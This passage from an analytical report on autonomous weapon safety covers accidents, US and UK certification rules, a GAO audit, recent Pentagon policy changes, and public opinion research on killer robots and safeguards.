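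The soldiers had set the guns to manual, although early press reports, including The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007), raised the possibility of a software glitch. In electric mode, a computer keeps an Oerlikon's barrels within boundaries that the crew sets in advance. In manual mode, the crew aims the gun and clamps it in place, so the restraint is mechanical. The gun was not selecting targets, so the accident is not evidence of an autonomous weapon firing on its crew.

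*Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that a military board of inquiry blamed a failed mechanical connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Inspectors found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. The board also said that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer, which the minister did not name, had not told South Africa. According to ITWeb, the board and the police ruled out a software glitch and human negligence.

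In Politicsweb's *Release Lohathla Report*, Pieter Groenewald of the opposition party Freedom Front Plus did not accept that this settled the matter. He said the gun also had static safety pins to restrict its field of fire. If so, the broken part explains why the gun could swing freely, but not why the pins failed to stop it. Someone may have left the pins out, they may have broken, or they may not have worked the way Groenewald believed. He called for the full report and asked whether anyone had been negligent.

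The gun had lost its mechanical restraint, and the computerised boundaries did not apply in the mode the crew was using. A limit that works in only one mode gives no protection when soldiers switch to another, which they are most likely to do when something needs repair.

The accident also shows that a large number of safely fired rounds is weak evidence that a limit will hold. Two days earlier, another battery had carried out the same exercise with eight guns, each of which fired between 500 and 800 rounds safely. If 10 of 48 guns already had sheared pins, a random selection of eight would have had about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. Thousands of rounds could therefore be fired safely even though a gun had a damaged pin. Even a steel pin is a dependable limit only if someone knows that it can break and inspects it.

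### Drone boats off California

In July 2025 the US Navy tested autonomous boats from the American manufacturers Saronic and BlackSea off California. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its side, shot over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported that August. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed.

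A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain went into the water, and rescuers pulled him out.

One anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. After the accidents, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, suspended a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

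If the source is right, testing the parts separately would not have been enough. A collision monitor can detect an obstacle correctly and still fail if its stop command never reaches the engine. Designers can reduce that risk by wiring the monitor directly to the throttle so that the boat slows down whenever the connection fails. Preventing the towing accident required an even simpler limit, such as a switch for cutting engine power before anyone attaches a tow line. Without an official account, outsiders cannot tell whether the boats lacked such a switch, the crew failed to use it, or it broke.

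## Who certifies an autonomous weapon, and against what standard?

No single American authority certifies an autonomous weapon. Testers, safety boards and lawyers each examine part of it, and some weapons also need approval from three top Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2023, sets out these checks.

Suppose the US Army already owns the patrol robot, which needs an operator's approval before each attack. The Army now wants a version that keeps fighting when the enemy jams the radio. If the new version loses contact with its operator, it will attack armoured vehicles inside its boundary without approval.

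### Which weapons need senior approval

The original robot needs no senior approval, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons. The exemption does not cover a weapon with any mode in which the military intends it to work autonomously. The new robot has such a mode, so it needs approval even if its crews expect jamming only a few nights a year.

The directive also exempts three kinds of autonomous weapon:

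- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as radio jamming.

All three exemptions cover attacks on equipment, not on people. Officials have to record why a weapon qualifies, once before formal development and again before fielding. An exempt weapon still needs testing and a legal review.

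The directive's exemption for defensive weapons depends on their purpose, regardless of their safety record. Patriot broadly fits the description of an exempt weapon when it defends a base against missiles, even though it shot down two friendly jets in 2003. The directive does not cover mines.

### What the designers have to show

An autonomous weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further operator input before continuing. The 2012 version of this rule covered only time limits.

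Under this duty, the new robot has to break off if an enemy carrier it is chasing retreats over the bridge, because the enemy is jamming the radio and the robot cannot ask an operator what to do. The Army therefore needs to build the time limit and the boundary into the robot itself. The directive lets the designers choose the mechanism.

Testers must try the robot in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. For example, a team playing the enemy might fake the satellite signal or park excavators with hot engines near the depot. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour. The controls must show a trained operator what the robot is doing, which actions it will take by itself, and how to switch its functions on and off.

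The directive requires anti-tamper measures and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or an intruder could cause. Designers could encrypt the robot's memory so that an enemy who captures it cannot read the target library. They could also make the robot reject software without a valid digital signature, which would keep both enemies and impatient crews from installing a version without the boundary.

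The US fuze standard sets a maximum failure rate, but the directive requires only an acceptable level of risk. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Until officials agree on a figure for a particular weapon, two careful reviewers could disagree about whether it passes, even with the same test results.

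### Two approvals

The first approval comes before formal development. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all have to agree. They check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

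In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the three reviewers need evidence rather than plans. Testers must have assessed the robot in realistic conditions, including against enemy action. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and somebody must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. A working group with members from the legal, testing and AI offices supports the reviewers at both stages.

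The deputy secretary of defense can waive both senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. The weapon must still be tested and have a built-in way to end attacks that exceed the commander's limits.

Outsiders can seldom judge how strict the reviews are. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed. Congress has required annual reports on approvals and deployments through 2029.

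### How software earns a level of checking

The directive refers designers to MIL-STD-882E, the US military's general standard for system safety. For a mechanical part, engineers rate how severe an accident would be and how likely it is. Likelihood is hard to estimate for software, because a program does not wear out and the failures of an old version are a poor guide to a new one. The standard therefore rates software by the severity of a possible accident and by how much control the software has over dangerous hardware.

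The standard has four severity categories. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone, critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital, and marginal if it could cost someone at least a day's work. Anything less is negligible. The standard also sets thresholds for financial and environmental damage.

The table shows the level of checking for each combination, from 1, the strictest, to 5.

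| What the software controls | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It acts alone, and nothing can reliably intervene before an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| It acts alone, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A person or another system has to complete its commands, and there are redundant, independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
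| It gives an operator safety information, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator's response | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, engineers analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Level 2 omits the code analysis, and level 3 also omits the design analysis. Level 4 requires only safety tests, and level 5 requires no safety-specific work.

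The new robot could kill a farmer by mistake, so its attack software belongs in the first column. Without an independent safeguard, the software needs level 1 checks. If the designers add a monitor that can cut power to the launcher, the software moves down one row but still needs level 1 checks. A single monitor therefore does not reduce the checking required for the Army's robot, whereas the ASTM approach to run-time assurance puts most of the burden of proof on the monitor.

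The original robot, which needs an operator's permission, could qualify for level 2 if it also has redundant, independent safeguards. Engineers could then skip the code analysis, partly because a person has to approve each attack. That is reasonable only if the operator really checks the machine's choices, and the training of the Patriot crews shows that an army cannot assume this.

An image classifier poses a different problem because analysing its code does not show what it will treat as a tank. The standard does not ban such software. If a programme leaves level 1 work incomplete, the resulting risk counts as high, and under the department's acquisition rules only the service's top acquisition official can accept it, after a representative of the future users agrees. The Army could therefore field a robot that nobody fully understands if that official accepts the risk.

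### Safety boards and lawyers

The programme's own engineers do most of this analysis, and they want their weapon to succeed. Each US service therefore has weapon safety reviewers outside the programme. The Navy set up its main board after the 1967 fire aboard the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal, in which a rocket fired accidentally on the flight deck and 134 sailors died. The board reviews weapons containing explosives several times during development, and a specialist panel examines their software.

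These boards have long experience of explosives, fuzes and accidental launches, so they are well placed to notice that the patrol robot could fire inside the depot while a mechanic is repairing it. They are less familiar with safety problems such as whether the robot will recognise an excavator a kilometre away, and the evidence on that will come mainly from the weapon's operational tests.

Lawyers ask whether the military can use the weapon lawfully at all. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it has reviewed the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. Its lawyers ask whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether its design would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether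 it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning nobody could direct it at a lawful target.

An ordinary rifle passes this review because soldiers can use it lawfully, even though they could also use it to shoot a prisoner. The patrol robot is harder to review because its software makes part of the targeting decision. To decide whether a commander can direct it at lawful targets, the lawyers need testers to tell them how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, and in which surroundings. They might approve the robot for an empty valley and forbid its autonomous mode in a town, but that restriction would be only an order unless the designers also built it into the robot. The lawyers also cannot settle in advance whether a particular attack would be proportionate.

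### When a change requires a new approval

Under the directive, an approved weapon has to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets, or the countermeasures its users expect from the enemy change substantially enough to fall outside the original approval. For example, if engineers retrain the robot's classifier with pictures of a new enemy vehicle six months after approval, the robot could need both reviews again.

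Moving the robot from the valley to a market town would probably require new approvals, even if its software stayed the same. Adding artillery trucks to its target list probably would too. It is less clear whether retraining its classifier would. If the new classifier has the same structure and target list, the Army could argue that the algorithm has not substantially changed, although the robot may now make different mistakes. The directive gives no numerical test for "substantially".

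Even a change that needs no new approval requires testing to check that it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers also have to look for new operating states. For the patrol robot, these could include "patrolling", "waiting for permission" and "attacking". If an update lets the robot move straight from "radio lost" to "attacking", testers may have to repeat the operational tests on the whole system. This rule suits hand-written software because engineers can list its states, but a retrained classifier can change which vehicles the robot attacks without adding a state.

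The directive requires the military to be able to reprogram an AI-enabled weapon quickly, partly to correct mistakes, but every correction can make earlier test results less relevant. Frequent retraining is practical only if the Army can repeat the important tests just as often.

### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence published its main rules on military AI, *JSP 936*, in November 2024. They cover AI throughout defence, whereas the American directive covers autonomy in weapons. The wartime Fido torpedo selected its targets with simple circuits, so it might meet the American definition but would not come under rules for AI. A language model that recommends targets to a headquarters would come under the British rules, but would come under the American directive only if it is part of a weapon system.

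*JSP 936* makes senior officers in Britain's main defence organisations responsible for AI and requires teams to assess the ethical risks of their projects. Riskier projects need approval at a higher level. Teams must also show that their AI is dependable throughout its life, including after updates. Additional Protocol I, which Britain has joined, requires weapons reviews, and military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre conduct them.

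Britain also states its general safety standard differently. Its defence organisations must reduce risks to life until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A team argues this in a safety case, a structured set of claims and evidence that a system is safe for a stated use in stated surroundings. If a second heat sensor would halve the patrol robot's false targets at a modest cost, a British team would need a good reason to leave it out, even if the robot already met its error-rate goal. An American reviewer could accept the robot without the sensor if the remaining risk was acceptable and the robot could do its job. However, the British principle was developed for the safety of workers and the public, and it is less clear how it applies to civilians near an enemy target in wartime.

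NATO does not certify its members' weapons. In 2021 the alliance adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, including lawfulness, reliability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A NATO review board for data and AI began work on a certification standard in 2023. A common standard could spare companies proving the same thing to each government, but members still decide for themselves which weapons to field.

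### Ten projects under audit

Written rules protect people only if programmes follow them. The most recent public evidence on American practice comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examines how the Pentagon applies its "Responsible AI" policy, including six tenets set out in a 2021 memo.

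GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, about one AI project each. Some of the projects recognise targets automatically, while others process surveillance or help with decisions. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports these answers:

| Question | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
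| Do any of the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 no |
| Will someone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 don't know |

The six projects with identified risks are not necessarily the most dangerous, because a team that has found no risks may have a safe system or may not have looked hard enough. The three "don't know" answers are more worrying, because somebody has to notice when target-recognition software gets worse, as it can when the enemy changes its camouflage.

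According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, the GAO director who led the review, stressed that some projects were at an early stage and that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction. The tenets' lack of binding force matters less for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI, which builds on the tenets, and senior reviewers have to check this. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 pieces of work were unfinished by April 2026. Reviewers may therefore be judging weapons by a plan whose supporting tools and guidance are incomplete.

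The office that oversees the plan had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and did not expect to hire more people during a reorganisation. Its coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during this gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with.

Some obstacles affect the technical evidence directly. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the GAO report, includes an Air Force response that commercial models come with too little information about their data and algorithms. The weapons directive requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit and understand, so a weapon could struggle to pass if a supplier keeps these details secret. The Marine Corps responded that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where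 much of the work on weapons takes place.

The survey is good evidence of gaps in particular projects, but it cannot show how common those gaps are and is weak evidence about the safety of American autonomous weapons as a whole. It covered 10 of at least 378 AI projects, and GAO did not present the ten as a representative sample. The officials answered between June and August 2025, before the Pentagon adopted a faster AI strategy in January 2026, although GAO updated its case summaries through March. The survey also did not check whether weapons had passed the reviews under Directive 3000.09.

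The Pentagon has also cut the office that oversees its operational testing. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the weapons programmes would judge their tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and give up its contractor support, arguing that many of its functions were redundant. The services run most operational tests themselves, so the cut does not mean that half the testing will stop. But the office now has about half as many people to do the jobs Directive 3000.09 gives it, including approving the operational test plans for major programmes and overseeing standards for testing a weapon after it changes.

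### Pressure for speed

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *NSPM-11*, a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. In early December the 2023 directive was still the latest version available to the public.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to speed up adoption while ensuring that systems are "robust, steerable, controllable". An annual review also has some merit for safety, since rules written in 2023 may not fit software retrained every few weeks. Just Security also favours updating the directive's definitions, though not a complete overhaul.

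Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the short deadline. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the signing, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that if an American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country's government might restrict US bases or flights. An enemy could therefore try to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

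Gallego asked for answers within two weeks to six questions, including whether the department had assessed this threat and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. He wrote before a revision existed, so his letter is not evidence that the revision would weaken any particular safeguard. But the 2003 Tornado shootdown, in which a US battery killed two British airmen, shows that friendly fire against an ally is a real danger. In September three other Democratic senators wrote that they were increasingly concerned that agencies were putting AI adoption ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times.

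The Pentagon has already sped up approvals for counter-drone weapons. Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 that bars a service from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that officials are to grant interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. In November, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Hegseth had issued a corrected version.

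Reusing a review can save months without reducing safety. If the Navy has shown that a launcher will not fire when dropped, the Army has little to gain from repeating the test. The danger is treating two different uses as the same. A gun that shoots down drones may be safe over a desert base, but beside a civilian airport its missed rounds could hit a terminal and its radar would pick up many more harmless aircraft. The memo allows a new review in such a case if someone recognises the difference.

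The memo also makes refusal harder than approval in some respects. An official who rejects a request has to send a written explanation to a central task force, and commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Delay is dangerous when drones are attacking a base, but a tired official with a doubtful case may find it easier to approve the request than to justify a refusal. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo leaves the rules for using these weapons unchanged and does not authorise compromises to safety.

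These changes matter more because many autonomous counter-drone weapons would not need senior approval. The directive exempts, for example, an operator-supervised gun that defends a base against a drone swarm. The main checks on such a gun are the safety review, the legal review and the operational tests, and the memo shortens or reuses two of them.

Congress has not settled the matter either. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Only the Senate version contains this provision, which resembles Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Putting testers and users under one commander could produce more realistic tests and quicker repairs.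 It could also leave a commander eager for new weapons in charge of judging whether they work, which makes an independent testing office more important.

### Certify the weapon or control each attack?

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Mary Cummings, a professor and former fighter pilot, says the debate puts too much faith in the person who approves an attack. She proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". People would use rigorous tests to decide beforehand whether a weapon performs better than humans would in similar circumstances. A weapon certified this way would not need a person to approve every attack.

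Her argument rests on cases where human control failed. People chose and reviewed the coordinates for the Belgrade bomb, and pilots misidentified the two American helicopters over Iraq. A person under stress, with little time and bad information, may not make an attack any safer. Certifiers, by contrast, have months to examine the evidence, and they can reject a weapon without leaving soldiers exposed in battle.

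Cummings's standard would be hard to meet. To show with 95% confidence that the patrol robot does better than soldiers who mistake one harmless vehicle in 1,000 for a target, testers would have to present it with about 3,000 harmless vehicles, in conditions like those of the war, without it making an error. They would also need a reliable error rate for the soldiers. Cummings doubted that engineers knew how to test learned image recognition, so her proposal does not justify fielding such weapons now. It is more promising for fixed targets, such as buildings, which a weapon can compare with stored images before it strikes.

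The International Committee of the Red Cross argues instead that the law of war requires users to judge each attack in its own circumstances, and that they therefore need to be able to limit a weapon's targets, area and duration and to supervise it. A certifier who finds that a robot recognises tanks well still cannot know whether a family will be sheltering beside a tank at the time of an attack, or whether destroying the tank will still bring any military advantage. An enemy can also change tactics after the tests, which can make a sound certificate misleading.

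Cummings's criticism is strongest when the human check is already weak, as it was for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Better criteria, fixed and tested before the war, might have done more to protect the jet than the crew could in a minute. The Red Cross's argument is strongest when an operator has time and a useful picture, like the one who noticed the excavator's digging arm. With the new version of the robot and a jammed radio, nobody would see the arm, and the farmer's life would depend on whether the certifiers had tested the robot on excavators at night.

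## Does public fear create demand for safeguards?

Certifiers answer to the government that wants the weapon, so the public can influence them only indirectly. One theory holds that the market produces safeguards instead, because people fear killer robots and manufacturers add safeguards to calm that fear and sell their products. Isaac Asimov described a version of this in his 1940s science fiction. The company in his stories builds into every robot's brain Three Laws that rank human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third, and it cites the laws to reassure a public that fears its products.

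Asimov also imagined how such safeguards could fail. In "Runaround", manufacturers try to prevent a ban by building robots that will not move without a human rider, but governments ban robots from Earth anyway. In "Little Lost Robot", a government project secretly obtains robots with a weakened First Law because the full version interferes with its work.

The theory that public fear creates demand for safeguards assumes that people fear autonomous weapons, that safeguards lower that fear, and that fear changes what companies build or governments buy. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the public may fear these weapons but have no influence over weapons contracts.

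### Most people object, for several reasons

The polling company Ipsos asked people in many countries the same question in 2017, 2018 and 2020. It asked how they felt about the use in war of weapons "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention". The last two polls were for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on such weapons. Opposition rose from 56% in the first poll to 61% in the second, according to *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019).

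Opposition to fully autonomous weapons was still 61% in the third survey, which covered 20,505 adults in 28 countries. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that 21% were in favour and 17% had no opinion. India was the only country with a majority in favour, at 56%, but the Indian sample was more urban, educated or affluent than the country's population.

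People can oppose a weapon without being afraid of it. Ipsos asked opponents of autonomous weapons for their reasons and let them choose more than one. 66% said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% that they might suffer technical failures. Those who cited technical failures make up only about a quarter of everyone Ipsos polled. A geofence or a run-time monitor could address their worry, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to a machine deciding to kill, although a requirement for human permission before each attack might.

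A newer poll with milder wording found less opposition. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, in January 2026 for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was rated lowest in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. This does not show that opposition has faded since 2020, because the new question described a defensive system attacking "enemy units", while the old one described machines that choose their own targets.

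Jungherr and colleagues expected people who see AI as a danger to society to be less supportive of its military use, but found them slightly more supportive, even of the fully autonomous defence system. Some of these people may think their country cannot do without such a powerful technology. A single survey cannot confirm that explanation, but the result suggests that fear of AI does not automatically lead people to demand restraints on it.

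American polls show the same mixture of unease and conditional support. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48% of respondents opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries, while 39% were in favour. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), opinions changed when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was already working on such weapons.

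Support for human control is much broader. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 79% of Americans said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Democrats and Republicans agreed at the same rate. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 49% of the 1,976 adults in the same poll favoured researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and 21% favoured deployment.

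The most direct question about safeguards comes from an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which asked 2,200 people whether the US military should adopt safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons with no human oversight. The group stated its result in the title of its summary, *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance Autonomous Weapons*. But the question covers both uses, so someone worried only about surveillance would also have answered yes.

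### What changes people's minds

Polls record what people think before anyone tells them how well a weapon works, and that information can change their answers. In a 2016 study by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, 48% of American respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 38% supported them when given no added context. Opposition fell to 27% when he told people that the weapons would protect US troops and work better than remote-controlled ones.

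Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey Horowitz built on, disputed what this meant. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), she objected that his prompts presented possible advantages as facts and never mentioned civilian deaths or malfunctions. She also said that 50% remained opposed after the prompts. That is no lower than the 48% baseline, so her figure and the 27% probably describe different versions of the scenario.

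Horowitz (2016) replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* that he had also told some people that autonomous weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He had left out versions in which they were worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them, and he expected bad news to increase that opposition.

The dispute between Carpenter and Horowitz was partly legal. The Martens clause, a provision in the law of war, invokes the "dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty applies, and advocates of a ban cite polls as evidence of that conscience. Carpenter argues that the public conscience consists of people's moral beliefs, which Horowitz's prompts told respondents to set aside. The more important limitation for the question of safeguards is that his prompts described military advantages but no safeguards.

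The behaviour of rival states can also weaken opposition. In *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, Horowitz says that people's moral qualms disappear once they hear that adversaries are developing and deploying the weapons. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, support was closely correlated with a belief that other countries were competing. People may therefore fear an enemy's robots and want more robots for their own army.

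*Algorithmic Aversion?* comes closer to testing safeguards because it varied the risk of error. In June 2022 the researchers told 999 Americans about a UN-backed operation against insurgents in Nigeria. A commander could use either a drone flown by a human pilot or one that chose its own targets to attack a suspected training camp in a village. When the scenario gave no error rates, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone.

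Other groups read figures from previous operations on how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents. When the two drones were equally accurate, the odds of someone choosing the autonomous one doubled. When the autonomous drone was slightly more accurate, the odds rose another tenfold. These changes correspond to support rising from 7% to about 13%, and then to about 60%. A much larger accuracy advantage made no significant further difference.

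People had apparently assumed that the autonomous drone was worse. In a separate survey, 300 Americans put its risk of misidentifying a target at about 55% on average, compared with 37% for the piloted drone. But those who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the pilot, so accuracy does not explain all of the resistance.

Another group read that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful civilian deaths. This made no significant difference, although 57% of people in a further survey thought legal accountability would be harder to establish for an autonomous drone. The responsibility advisor described earlier, which has an operator sign for each obligation, might help a court after a bad attack, but the first result gives little reason to expect it to reassure the public beforehand.

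In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues repeated the test of error rates in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. The earlier result is therefore less likely to be specific to Americans or to attacks on insurgents.

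These experiments only partly support the second claim. They presented a lower error rate as fact, without describing a monitor, geofence or other mechanism that might produce it. A real manufacturer would have to prove its figure with thousands of test runs. An invented figure would probably have reassured the respondents just as well, since they could not check it.

Human control has a clearer effect. In the nine-country survey, support fell as the machine took over more of the decision. Between human approval and full autonomy, support fell more when the task was killing than when it was jamming enemy communications. However, the same people rated different tasks, so the comparison isolates the effect of human approval less cleanly than an experiment would.

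Some fear comes from films, and engineers have little influence over it. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter note in Good Authority, a politics site, that campaigners and journalists illustrate the debate with images from popular culture. They also describe an experiment on whether science fiction affects opinion. People who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and a reminder of such films strengthened the link among these viewers. Heavy viewers may differ from other people in other ways, so the films are not necessarily the cause.

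### Arkin's survey of four groups

Ronald Arkin's project on the ethical governor included a survey that asked directly about limits on the robot. Moshkina and Arkin's *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* reports 430 usable responses, collected in 2007 from the public and from people with experience in the military, policymaking or robotics research. Some respondents had experience in more than one of these fields.

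| Share of each group who | Public (116) | Military (127) | Policymakers (69) | Roboticists (234) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept an autonomous robot in situations involving lethal force | 25% | 44% | 45% | 31% |
| want higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers | 70% | 58% | 62% | 67% |
| accept that a robot may refuse an unethical order | 65% | 60% | 49% | 56% |

Across all groups, 66% wanted higher standards for robots than for soldiers and only 2% wanted lower ones. This is good evidence that people who think about armed robots want limits on them, but weaker evidence that limits would make the robots acceptable. When Moshkina and Arkin asked about particular jobs, such as guarding prisoners, they specified that the robot would follow the same rules of engagement as a soldier. On average, 51% accepted the autonomous robot, compared with 73% for a robot under a soldier's control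 and 85% for a human soldier. Nobody rated a robot without those rules, so the survey cannot show how much the rules increased acceptance.

The answers about refusing orders point to a possible conflict. A commander could not override a robot's refusal of an unethical order, and policymakers, who might have to approve such a robot, liked the idea least. But the survey included only 69 policymakers, and all participants volunteered, many after seeing notices in robotics newsletters or the press. Of the 268 state legislators the researchers emailed in Georgia and Oregon, 13 replied.

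Arkin's military respondents were more accepting of autonomous weapons than his public respondents were. Carpenter's 2013 survey found the opposite, according to another article in Good Authority, with members of the military opposing autonomous weapons more strongly than civilians did.

### Six robot makers promise not to arm their products

Testing the third claim requires cases in which a company or buyer changed its behavior. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the dog-like robot Spot, published an open letter with Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They promised not to arm their general-purpose mobile robots or help others do so. Pictures of robot dogs carrying guns had been circulating for about a year, and the signatories warned that armed versions would "harm public trust in the technology".

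The companies openly treated public fear as a reason for restraint. They also had a commercial interest in restraint, because they sold robots for factories, warehouses and laboratories, where customers would not want staff to associate the machines with killing.

The letter led mainly to written restrictions rather than built-in ones. The companies said they would review customers' intended uses when possible and explore technical features to reduce the risk, but they named no feature or deadline. An effective feature would be difficult to design. A robot can reject unapproved software, but a rifle with its own radio and trigger doesn't need the robot to do anything except carry it, and the robot's sensors may not distinguish it from other equipment weighing a few kilograms.

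The promise also largely excluded the military market. It covered only the signatories' own robots, and they stated explicitly that they did not object to existing technology that governments use for defence. Ghost Robotics, an American company that sells robot dogs to armed forces, did not sign. It had shown one with a rifle at an army trade fair in 2021. In 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle during an exercise with Cambodia, and several news reports noted that it resembled a Unitree model. If they were right, a military armed a Unitree robot despite the manufacturer's promise.

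### San Francisco changes its mind in a week

San Francisco's police robots were remote-controlled machines for jobs such as bomb disposal, and none chose targets. A California law requires police forces to have elected officials approve their policies on military-style equipment, so in November 2022 the police asked the city's Board of Supervisors to let them use robots for lethal force in extreme cases. They said they had no plans to arm the robots with guns but might send one in with an explosive charge, as Dallas police did in 2016 to kill a gunman.

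On 29 November the board approved the policy by eight votes to three. It allowed lethal force only when lives were at imminent risk and other options had failed or would not work, and only a few senior officers could authorise it. Protests and national news coverage followed. On 6 December the board voted to forbid lethal use temporarily and sent the question back to a committee.

Public pressure changed what a buyer could do with its robots, but not the robots themselves. The safeguards in the first policy were rules for officers, and they failed to calm opponents, who wanted the city to drop the lethal option altogether. The protesters were also objecting to police violence, so it is hard to say how much of the pressure came from fear of robots. The supervisors also debated the policy in public and had to face local voters, while the Pentagon officials who approve autonomous weapons do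 neither.

### Bans, labels and engineering

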